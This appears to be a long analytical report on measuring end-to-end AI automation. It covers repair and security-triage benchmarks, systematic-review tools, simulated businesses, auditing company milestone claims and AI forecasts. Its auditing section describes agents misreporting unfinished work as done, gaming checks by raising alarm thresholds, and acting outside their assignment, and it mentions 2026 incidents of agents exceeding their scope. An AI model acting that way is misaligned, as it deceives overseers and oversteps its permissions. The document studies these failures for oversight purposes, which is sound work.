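After choosing the right action, an agent still has to make a repair that works and lasts. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an hour for each of 20 repair tasks, seven on real business software and 13 on a workplace chat system built for the test. An agent passed only if the service ran normally under continuing traffic and the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the trigger without damaging anything else. The best configuration passed 64.3% of the time. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% across its reasoning settings and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54%.

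Agents usually took their first correct action within a few minutes. In 1,638 of about 3,000 attempts, they carried out every action in the reference solution, but 41% of those attempts failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped too soon, while a backlog was still draining or damaged records remained. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, often by changing a setting it had already corrected. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest lifted the pass rate by 4.6 percentage points, which could be chance, and multiplied the cost by 2.3.

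These failures occur in the "confirm" step of the overnight run. An agent may restart the run correctly and report success after two minutes, then miss a second jump in the loss ten minutes later. A milestone for monitoring could require the run to stay healthy for a set time before the agent reports success.

Experienced people seem to be much better at this work than automated systems. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a test on live databases, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. That system may have used weaker models than those in *Incident-Arena*, so the gap could be smaller today.

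### When the faults keep coming

In most of these tests, the agent is told at the start that something has broken. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead put agents in charge of a running service for 90 minutes, with about sixty faults in the first hour. A program woke the agent every two minutes and showed it the accumulated alerts. About six faults were active at a time, and the agent had to work out which alerts belonged together.

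The best agent linked 78% of the faults to the right alerts and located 49%, but repaired only 1.7% while they were still active. No agent in the main runs repaired more than 2.4%. A fixed set of rules with no language model repaired 2.4% and had the second-highest overall score.

The near-zero repair rate makes agents look weaker than they are. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes before the testers removed it, and the best agent's few successful repairs took a median of almost eight minutes. Tian and colleagues also used inexpensive models, on a budget of less than $8 per run. When one of the agents faced five faults in a run instead of sixty, it handled 17% of them from alert to repair, though other conditions differed too. A training run with one fault a night is closer to the single incidents in *Incident-Arena*.

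| Test | Noticing the fault | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis and IBM, Claude Opus 4.7 | Given | 47% | Not tested |
| Clark and colleagues, Claude Code | Given | 73% | 76% |
| Qi and colleagues, strongest models | Given | 91–99.7% | 37–60% chose a valid action |
| Fu and colleagues, best configuration | Given | Not graded | 64% |
| Tian and colleagues, best agent | 78% | 49% | 1.7% |

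The rows use different tasks and scoring, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Success falls sharply after diagnosis in two of them, but not in Clark and colleagues' test, where the agent could keep trying remedies until the symptoms stopped.

None of these repair scores measures how often an agent would "repair" a healthy system. Of the 13 benchmarks that Fu and colleagues compare, only ORCA-bench fully covers cases in which the right response is to change nothing, but it tests diagnosis rather than repair. Most nights of monitoring are quiet, so the repair scores leave out much of the job. Those quiet nights may also raise OpenAI's 79% for monitoring training runs.

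### Security alerts

A security team receives alerts from software that watches for suspicious activity. In *triage*, the first stage, an analyst closes each alert or escalates it to a colleague for deeper investigation. Many alerts are harmless, but estimates of the share vary widely. *CORTEX* (2025) cites industry reports of 40% to 45% and academic estimates near 99%. A wrongly closed alert may never be reviewed again, so missed threats and false alarms need to be counted separately.

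Few studies with a published method compare an AI agent with human analysts on the same alerts. *SIR-Bench* (2026) comes fairly close. Its agent missed 14 of 475 real threats (2.9%) and raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases (27%). The paper gives typical ranges for human analysts of 10% to 15% of threats missed and 20% to 30% false alarms, but these come from general operational data, and analysts might do better or worse on the test cases. Real threats made up 60% of the test. If only one alert in 100 were a real threat and the agent's error rates stayed the same, fewer than 4% of its escalations would be real.

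Some tests are too small to estimate a system's miss rate precisely. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 34 of 35 alerts correctly, but only five were attacks, and it missed one. Detecting four out of five attacks is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack. Agents had to search the logs for evidence before closing or escalating each alert. Five common designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. When their searches returned nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty search may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. One design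 corrected 16 errors this way but introduced 79 new ones.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system in which one agent makes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third judges between them. The judge needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts for analysts to review. This supports the earlier suggestion that a fresh copy of the agent should review each overnight diagnosis.

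However, the test was easier than it looks, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, whereas AIDA missed seven and raised about twelve. Nobody could have known beforehand which rules to pick, but the result is little evidence of how well AIDA would detect attacks that look like ordinary activity. Tsegai and colleagues also designed AIDA after studying other agents' mistakes on the same alerts.

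A sensible division of labour is to let an AI agent close what it judges harmless and send the rest to people. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), a trial with 167 analysts, describes this arrangement. The agent caught 80% of malicious emails. Its "malicious" verdicts were right 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts 95% of the time, which together imply that one email in five was malicious. In a queue of 25, the agent would flag five emails, four of them rightly, and close the other 20, one of which would be malicious. The analyst would have four-fifths fewer emails to read, but one attack in five would get through without any person seeing it, even though 95% of the "not malicious" verdicts were right.

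### A systematic review, step by step

A *systematic review* answers a question, usually a medical one, by finding every relevant study and combining the results under rules fixed in advance. Cochrane, an international network, publishes some of the best-known ones. The work has five main steps:

- *Search.* The reviewers choose databases and search terms broad enough to catch every relevant study.
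- *Screening.* They compare titles and abstracts, and then full papers, with written criteria. Sensitivity is the share of relevant studies they keep, and specificity is the share of irrelevant ones they reject.
- *Data extraction.* They copy out details such as doses, numbers of patients and outcomes.
- *Risk of bias.* They judge whether flaws in each study could have distorted its result.
- *Synthesis.* They combine the results, often with a statistical *meta-analysis*, and decide how much confidence the evidence deserves.

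The boldest claim to have automated this work concerns otto-SR, from a team led by Christian Cao of the University of Toronto. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) reported that otto-SR had reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, work that would traditionally take about 12 work-years, and called its performance superhuman. The original abstract, reproduced by Price (2025) in *Research Article (preprint)*, described the system as an "end-to-end agentic workflow" that ran "from initial search to analysis".

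A promotional page titled *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* gives otto-SR a screening sensitivity of 96.7%, against 81.7% for people, and an extraction accuracy of 93.1%, against 79.7%. In a review with 200 data points, the system would make about 14 extraction errors and people about 41. Cao's conference abstract of the same title describes the human comparison group as graduate-level, so specialists with years of practice might have done better. On the 12 Cochrane reviews, otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found a median of two that the original authors had probably missed.

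The claim has since become narrower. The revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes a workflow for three of the most labour-intensive tasks: screening, extraction and risk-of-bias assessment. The conference abstract mentions only screening and extraction. The savings are still large, but a system that does two or three of the five steps hasn't automated the review from end to end.

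Outsiders have had little chance to check otto-SR's figures. Its developers hadn't released it to the public as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, and independent tests are hard to find. The best available substitutes are tests of other systems on the same steps.

Screening has the most encouraging results. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues tested six models on 23 Cochrane reviews, starting with a balanced set of relevant and irrelevant abstracts. Real searches return mostly irrelevant abstracts, so specificity matters more than a balanced set suggests. Otto-SR processed about 146,000 citations for its 12 reviews. If its specificity was 98%, almost 3,000 irrelevant papers would have passed the first screening, or about 240 per review.

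Extraction results vary more. An open-source system using OpenAI's o3 model reached 75% sensitivity, 77% specificity and 75% accuracy on newer papers held back for validation. In another test, with GPT-4o, changing the extraction method raised accuracy from 84% to 96%, which matched manual work, but the system's developers concluded that it couldn't yet replace people for numerical data. A meta-analysis depends most on those numbers, and a misplaced decimal point in one large trial can change the combined result even if every other entry is right.

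Judging the risk of bias is harder to score, because experienced reviewers often disagree. The published summary of *Large Language Model-Assisted Systematic Review*, a test against Cochrane data, reports that GPT-4o did very well at screening abstracts but that its accuracy in judging bias varied with the type of bias.

### What people still do in a review

Cochrane's handbook has traditionally required two people to independently select studies, extract outcome data and assess bias. Cochrane and three similar networks set up a joint AI Methods Group in 2024, according to Jiang's preprint on automated evidence synthesis. The networks' 2025 joint position statement allows review authors to use AI but leaves them responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. People therefore still set the question and criteria and check the AI's work.

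A review isn't automated from end to end if a second screener can overrule the AI or an author corrects the extracted numbers, because these people are doing part of the screening and extraction.

The case for checking is strongest for a review's final results. Otto-SR's updates produced newly significant results in two of the 12 reviews and removed significance in one. Some change is natural when a review adds new studies, but if a quarter of updates alter a finding that doctors may act on, someone should check whether a new trial or an extraction error caused each change.

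That problem recurs in a *living* systematic review, which authors keep up to date by repeating the search every month or so. This is partly monitoring work, and an agent that can rerun 12 reviews in two days seems well suited to it. Suppose two relevant studies appear each month. At 96.7% sensitivity, the agent would miss one about every 15 months, and that study might never be included unless somebody screened the old records again. But if the agent rescreened 5,000 old records each month and reversed its decision on about 1% of them, the authors would have to explain 50 changes a month with no new evidence behind them. Rerunning 12 reviews in two days doesn't show how otto-SR would handle a year of such updates.

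### Running a simulated business for months

Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, tests this kind of continuous duty. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and simulated time passes as it works. Each task is easy, but the agent has to remember what it ordered and act on that days later.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best run in *Vending-Bench* (2025) was competent throughout, but its shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. In that run, the agent assumed that an order had arrived before it had, and its attempts to restock the machine failed. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, and by message 245 of 1,076 it had announced that the business was closing. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it sent an emergency email about unauthorised charges. A simple check of the delivery date could have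 prevented all of this.

All the models in the study had runs that derailed, and the breakdowns had no clear connection with when a model's memory filled up. One false belief changed how the agent read everything that followed, so its later mistakes were not independent. This differs from the half-life model, in which small errors accumulate steadily.

An average can hide such a run. If eight of ten agents turn $500 into $2,000 and the other two lose everything, the average final balance is $1,600, a healthy profit, even though two of the ten businesses failed.

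Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and later ones should recover from a late delivery more often. The tests have also expanded. *AutoVend* (2026) lists Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, an "Arena" version in which several agents compete, and tests that simulate a supermarket and groups of online shops. Its own test adds multiple sites. It also points out that a final balance is little help in explaining why an agent succeeded or failed, so newer tests trace gains and losses to particular decisions. The equivalent for a monitoring milestone would be to record when the agent first went wrong and how long it took to recover.

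### Which of these workflows run from end to end

An AI agent's handling of a single computer incident can already meet the definition. In about 64% of attempts, the best agent in *Incident-Arena* took a report of trouble and returned a working service without help. This covers diagnosis, repair and confirmation for known kinds of fault in a test system, but not the long quiet periods in which an agent has to notice the trouble itself. An on-call engineer's job as a whole is only partly automated, and *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists verification, rollback and human oversight among the pieces that developers have to connect to agents' reasoning.

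Whether an AI agent handles security alerts end to end depends on what counts as finished work. If the work ends with a decision to close or escalate the alert, an agent such as AIDA completes triage by itself. If it ends when the threat is resolved, a person still has to handle every alert the agent escalates, and the alerts it closes include real threats it missed.

Screening and extraction for systematic reviews can run unattended, but no published result shows a system reliably handling the whole process from search to final judgement, and current guidance expects people to take part. The simulated shops run for months with no human step, which makes them the most complete example of end-to-end automation here, although no one loses real money if they go bankrupt.

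## Checking a claim that a milestone has been reached

Researchers who test agents on broken services or medical reviews usually publish their tasks and grading rules. A company that announces a milestone may publish neither, and it has a stake in whether the claim is accepted. An auditor with access to the company's records can check the claim in six steps. A reader without access can at least ask which steps the company took.

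### The procedure

Whoever checks the claim should write down the definition before looking at any results. For the overnight run, it might require the agent to handle 90% of faults on a particular cluster, from the first sign of trouble to an accurate morning report, with no human contact and no unrecoverable damage. The definition should also specify the version of the model and harness, the period of the test and the number of assignments.

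Fixing the period and the number prevents a company from testing until it gets lucky. Suppose an agent with a true success rate of 45% gets 40 fresh tasks every week, and the milestone is a success rate above 50%. The agent will pass by chance about one week in five. Over ten weeks, it has about a 90% chance of passing at least once, so a company that can choose which week to report will probably reach the milestone even if the agent never improves.

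The next step is to draw a random sample from all the assignments that people gave the agent in that period. The list has to include abandoned assignments, which are easy to miss because the researcher closes the session, does the job herself and leaves no result in the log. If an agent succeeded on 46 of the 100 assignments that ran to the end, and researchers abandoned another 50, its success rate across all 150 could be as low as 31%. Some abandoned assignments aren't the agent's fault, since a researcher may have cancelled the whole experiment. Researchers should record the reason when they stop an assignment, because they may not remember it months later.

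A success rate of 46% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way if it is measured on a sample of 200 assignments, and about 14 if the sample is 50. The auditor should sample rare kinds of work separately and at a higher rate. If only 2% of assignments would take a person several days, a random sample of 200 will contain about four of them, far too few to support a claim about work of that length.

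The auditor should then count every human intervention. The chat log contains the corrections that the researcher typed to the agent, but not the code she changed herself, the machines she restarted by hand or the permissions a colleague fixed. The project's version history and the cluster's command log should show most of these. The auditor should report how many interventions each assignment needed, because one approval is much less help than thirty corrections.

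Someone who didn't build the system should check the results, and that person must be free to publish unwelcome findings. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic could veto publication of the review. It didn't use the veto or redact anything. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wanted to limit such control to redactions in future, and the terms of its November assessment were consistent with that.

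The auditor should next report the spread between runs. The auditor could have the agent repeat 30 of the sampled assignments five times each, in a copy of the project where mistakes do no harm, and then calculate pass^k, which separates consistent agents from erratic ones. The auditor should also describe the worst runs individually, because an average can hide a serious failure such as the agent deleting the checkpoints.

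The final step is to repeat the test on new tasks. Engineers fix the weaknesses that a first test exposes, and a later model's training data may include the tasks, so a second score on the same list is weaker evidence than the first. The drop in score on new tasks can be large, as it was when Clark and colleagues gave their best agent unfamiliar faults.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Experts can't recheck thousands of assignments by hand, so companies use AI graders. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real successes that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of real failures that it fails. The observed success rate mixes successes that the grader passed correctly with failures that it passed by mistake:

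observed = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table applies the correction to an observed success rate of 46%. The error rates are illustrative values, not measurements of any company's grader.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
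| 90% | 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 80% | 35% |
| 80% | 95% | 55% |

With both values at 90%, the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out, but only because the true rate is close to 50%. At lower true rates, failures passed by mistake outnumber successes failed by mistake.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published its classifier's error rates, but its figures limit how high one of them can be. The share of failures that the classifier passes by mistake would be highest if the agents had failed every task, and it would then equal the observed success rate. That rate was 13% for four-to-eight-hour tasks in March, so, apart from sampling error, the classifier passed at most 13% of failures, and its specificity on those tasks was at least 87%. If that also held for two-to-four-hour tasks in October, and sensitivity was 95%, the true success rate behind the reported 46% was at least 40%. The weakest assumption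 is that specificity stayed the same. Newer agents may write more convincing reports of failed work, and a grader that relies on those reports would pass more of it.

An auditor can estimate the true rate more directly by having experts recheck some of the grader's verdicts. Suppose the experts confirm 72 of 100 passes and find that 3 of 100 failures were successes. If the grader passed 46% of all tasks, the true rate is 0.46 × 0.72 + 0.54 × 0.03, or about 35%. The experts shouldn't see the grader's verdict first, because it may influence theirs.

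Small checks leave a lot of doubt. If experts examine only 50 real failures and find that the grader caught 40, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. With a sensitivity of 95%, an observed success rate of 46% would then mean a true rate between 23% and 43%. Human experts should check at least part of the sample, because an AI grader may share the agent's blind spots. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026).

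### How long runs fail

The auditor can't tell from a corrected success rate what went wrong in the failed runs or whether the successful ones did damage. Five kinds of failure are common in long tasks, and each leaves evidence in a different place.

| Failure | Example from the overnight run | How an auditor can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports finished work that is wrong | It reports a recovery while the loss is still too high | Compare each statement in the report with the raw logs |
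| It passes a test by a shortcut | It raises the alarm threshold so that no alarm goes off | Look for changes to tests, thresholds and logging, then apply a test the agent has never seen |
| It carries an early error forward | It blames the wrong machine at 2 a.m. and spends the night repairing it | Find the first false conclusion, correct it and rerun the work from there |
| It stops too soon | It declares success two minutes after the restart | Check the run again hours later, and compare the time and money spent with the limits |
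| It acts outside the assignment | It stops a colleague's experiment to free up chips | Review logins, network connections and changes outside the project |

Wrong work that looks finished takes the most effort to find, because somebody has to redo part of it. Infobae reported that OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" that they had to review closely before using it at a larger scale. An early error can be nearly as hard to spot, because the later steps may all depend on it and agree with each other, so a consistency check will find nothing wrong. Correcting the error and rerunning the work from that step shows whether the agent would have failed anyway.

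An AI agent can produce a perfect result while acting outside its assignment. In several incidents during 2026, agents went beyond the scope their developers had given them. Task success alone therefore doesn't show that an agent can safely work unattended, and the auditor has to examine successful runs as well as failed ones. Even after 200 runs without a breach, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or one breach in every 67 runs.

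### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result itself. The wording it applied, "well-defined research tasks under human direction", seems to have first appeared in the announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI settled on it before or after seeing the results.

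One strength of the data is that they come from assignments researchers wanted done. Such assignments are new almost by definition, so the agents can't have memorised the answers. OpenAI also reported how often people intervened, which it could easily have left out. Fortune (2026) called the account unusually granular.

OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. In August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since the series began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent time a day at public prices. Researchers who don't pay the bill may use agents freely, so the spending is weak evidence of quality. Still, together with the success rates, it supports the claim that OpenAI has a system for carrying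 out well-defined tasks under human direction.

The other half of the definition, "tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days", has much weaker support. The headline success rates only cover tasks of up to eight hours, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published one for tasks of several days.

Extrapolating from OpenAI's success rates for work without intervention can't show how often agents complete three-day tasks with human help, which is the relevant rate because the definition allows direction. It does suggest that agents seldom finished such tasks alone when OpenAI made its announcement. If a three-day task is 24 working hours and each of OpenAI's two length bands is placed at its geometric midpoint, a METR-style curve through the October rates predicts 17% success on the task, and one through the March rates predicts 3%. Ord's half-life model, fitted to the October rate for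 four-to-eight-hour tasks, predicts about 1%.

OpenAI's claim is probably true as worded, mostly because the wording is easy to satisfy. It would be true if even a few researchers had each steered an agent through a three-day task. The published data don't show that this happened, and they provide no evidence that a researcher could hand over three days' work and come back to a correct result. OpenAI didn't claim this, but readers may well take "automated research intern" to mean it.

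The company could settle the matter with records it presumably has. It could select every assignment from one month that researchers had estimated in advance would take two to five days, publish how many the agents completed and how many interventions each assignment needed, and let outside researchers grade a random 50. For the automated researcher it wants by March 2028, it could publish the definition and choose the graders now, before there are results to judge.

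### Anthropic's staff survey

When a milestone is a safety threshold, a company often has to show that it hasn't reached it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not at or very close to fully automating research. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In May, METR published a critical assessment of this argument, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

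The most important survey question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. Anyone making a safety case needs to distinguish 40% from 1%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

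Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed them hard, and it rated the follow-up as a minor issue. But the follow-up could only lower the result, because nobody asked the other 11, some of whom may also have misunderstood the question or changed their minds.

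The survey's framing may have biased answers in the same direction. Its introduction told employees that their answers would help rule the next safety level out or in, and the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", so an employee who thought otherwise had to contradict the form.

The survey also couldn't resolve METR's objection that progress might speed up dramatically while people still chose the direction of research. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research during months of public use. So the conclusion was probably right, even though the survey couldn't establish it.

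### Anthropic's doubling threshold

The threshold now in dispute is met if Anthropic "observes or expects" a doubling of the pace of AI progress, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. Anthropic fixed this definition before the latest results, which is an advantage over OpenAI's "intern" milestone. But the measured pace is now very close to the threshold, which makes the claim difficult to check.

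In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "about two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

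In September, the system card (the published safety documentation) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5, according to thezvi. That minimum is consistent with a sustained doubling but doesn't establish one. METR estimated 1.9 in November, and the day after that estimate was published, Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that METR's findings meet the policy's conditions on both pace and cause. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and hadn't seen the unredacted report, so she offers an interpretation of the public evidence rather than new evidence.

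Cotra's argument about the cause may help explain why Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain in productivity when progress had only about doubled. She points out that researchers improve algorithms, while much of the growth in AI capability comes from larger training runs. If the two normally contribute equally and training runs keep growing at their old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. On the square-root model used earlier, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. That is close to the staff's estimate, which gives her argument some support, but Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and the staff polls are weak evidence too.

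The condition on pace is harder to establish from METR's figures. METR compared the past year with the average rate before October 2025, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. If the fastest earlier stretch was 20% quicker than the average, METR's factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. The policy also concerns capabilities as a whole, while METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks.

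Anthropic's position changed within days. In a stock-market filing on 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner wrote the article with a bot, so the exact wording is worth checking against the filing.

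The last two statements are compatible, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company. Anthropic has met the threshold under its own policy, which makes Anthropic the judge and treats its expectation as sufficient. It is still unclear whether the pace has already doubled. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not reached that point by mid-July, and METR's later estimate doesn't settle the question.

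A determination based on expectation is also very hard to check. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and forecasts for future models are among the material it had removed from METR's report. Companies also have good reason to use filings to warn investors about every risk they can think of, because shareholders may sue over one that was left out. But the determination has a downside for Anthropic, which had planned to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything in its AI development by the time it reached this point, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

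Anthropic could make its expectation testable by giving METR a dated forecast of its next three models' scores before training finishes. METR could later publish how close the forecast was without revealing how Anthropic built the models. Sam McCandlish's promised report on where the company stands against its policy would be a good place to announce this, but the report doesn't seem to have appeared by late November.

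Meeting this threshold is not evidence that any workflow runs end to end without people. Anthropic doesn't consider Mythos 5.2 close to replacing its research staff. In his reply to METR, which ETV Bharat printed, McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

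## Forecasters' milestones and the dates attached to them

Forecasts of automated research range from early 2027 to the next century. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about AI, but a lot of it comes from forecasters attaching their dates to very different events.

### What each forecast is about

AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), shows how much a question's wording can affect the forecast. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another asked the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, but the two dates are 69 years apart. People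 may picture a task as something short and self-contained, and an occupation as including everything that makes a job hard to hand over. Both questions ask what machines could do, so neither date is a forecast of when people would stop working.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and compares them with *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI): AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast is an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. If it arrives by then, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Because there is also a 20% chance that it won't arrive this century,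 the overall chance reaches 50% only when the chance conditional on arrival by 2100 reaches 62.5%, which is later than 2050.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has the most concrete resolution criteria. Its "weakly general AI" question requires a single system to pass a Turing test, solve puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, score well on a school mathematics exam and explore an old Atari game. Its question on the first general AI system adds a harder Turing test, broad exam knowledge, programming problems and the assembly of a model car. In July 2026 the site's forecasts were August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second. These criteria would be fairly easy for outsiders to judge, but they have little to do with research work, since an agent could look after training runs without being able to assemble a model car.

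Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported in May 2026. This milestone is the end-to-end automation of all AI development, but it still needs criteria for what counts as a successor. An agent that trained a tiny model unaided could fit the wording without producing what anyone would call a successor. More than twenty researchers tentatively extrapolated in a September 2026 paper that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame.

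The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published the most detailed forecasts of automated AI research. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, puts the arrival of a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence within months of each other in 2027. A *superhuman coder* is an AI system that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

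The AI Futures Project now mostly forecasts a slightly weaker milestone, the *automated coder*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Nobody will observe that choice, because no company has to make it. The definition also doesn't require end-to-end automation. If the engineers alone would finish 100 projects a year and the AI alone would finish 150, the company would keep the AI, even if only people could finish many of the projects.

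The test for a *superhuman AI researcher* is similar but covers research as a whole. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Milestone | What has to be true | How anyone would decide | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
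| Superhuman coder (*AI 2027*) | AI does any coding task of a company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply | Judgement | 2027 in the scenario |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | A company would rather lose all its software engineers than its coding AI | A hypothetical choice, estimated from other measures | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 (April 2026; slightly earlier in August) |
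| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | A hypothetical choice | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown (November 2026) |
| Every task (AI Impacts) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Survey question with no formal test | 2047 (2023 survey) |
| Every occupation (AI Impacts) | The same for every occupation | Survey question with no formal test | 2116 (2023 survey) |
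| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Most of the panel agrees | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if before 2100 |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | One system passes four tests | The written tests | August 2028 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | One system passes four harder tests, including a robotic one | The written tests | October 2032 |
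| Successor built without people (Clark) | AI builds its own successor with no human involvement | Not stated | 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Months-long projects (September 2026 paper) | AI automates research projects that take people months | Extrapolation | Mid-2028 |

### A forecast that moved later and then earlier

Kokotajlo's forecast dates changed within two years. Eli Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline in *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By the time the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median had moved beyond 2027. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while the model behind the scenario gave December 2028.

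In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Kokotajlo's estimate was then "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In April 2026 he moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November, both expected the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. A company that could do without its researchers could presumably do without its programmers too, so both must also have moved their dates for the automated coder to 2027 or earlier.

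These forecasts are also conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, which the AI Futures Project made explicit only in August. OpenAI has paused training more than once this year, so the milestones could arrive later than forecast even if the forecasters are right about the technology. Such a forecast needs a rule about how large a slowdown voids it, because otherwise the forecasters can blame any missed date on a pause.

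### From a time horizon to a date

Until the summer, the group's main method was to extrapolate METR's time horizons. The forecaster picks the horizon an automated coder would need, picks a success rate and assumes a doubling time D. The wait is then

months = D × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reads METR's chart as showing that Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026. If an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow about 500-fold, which takes about nine doublings.

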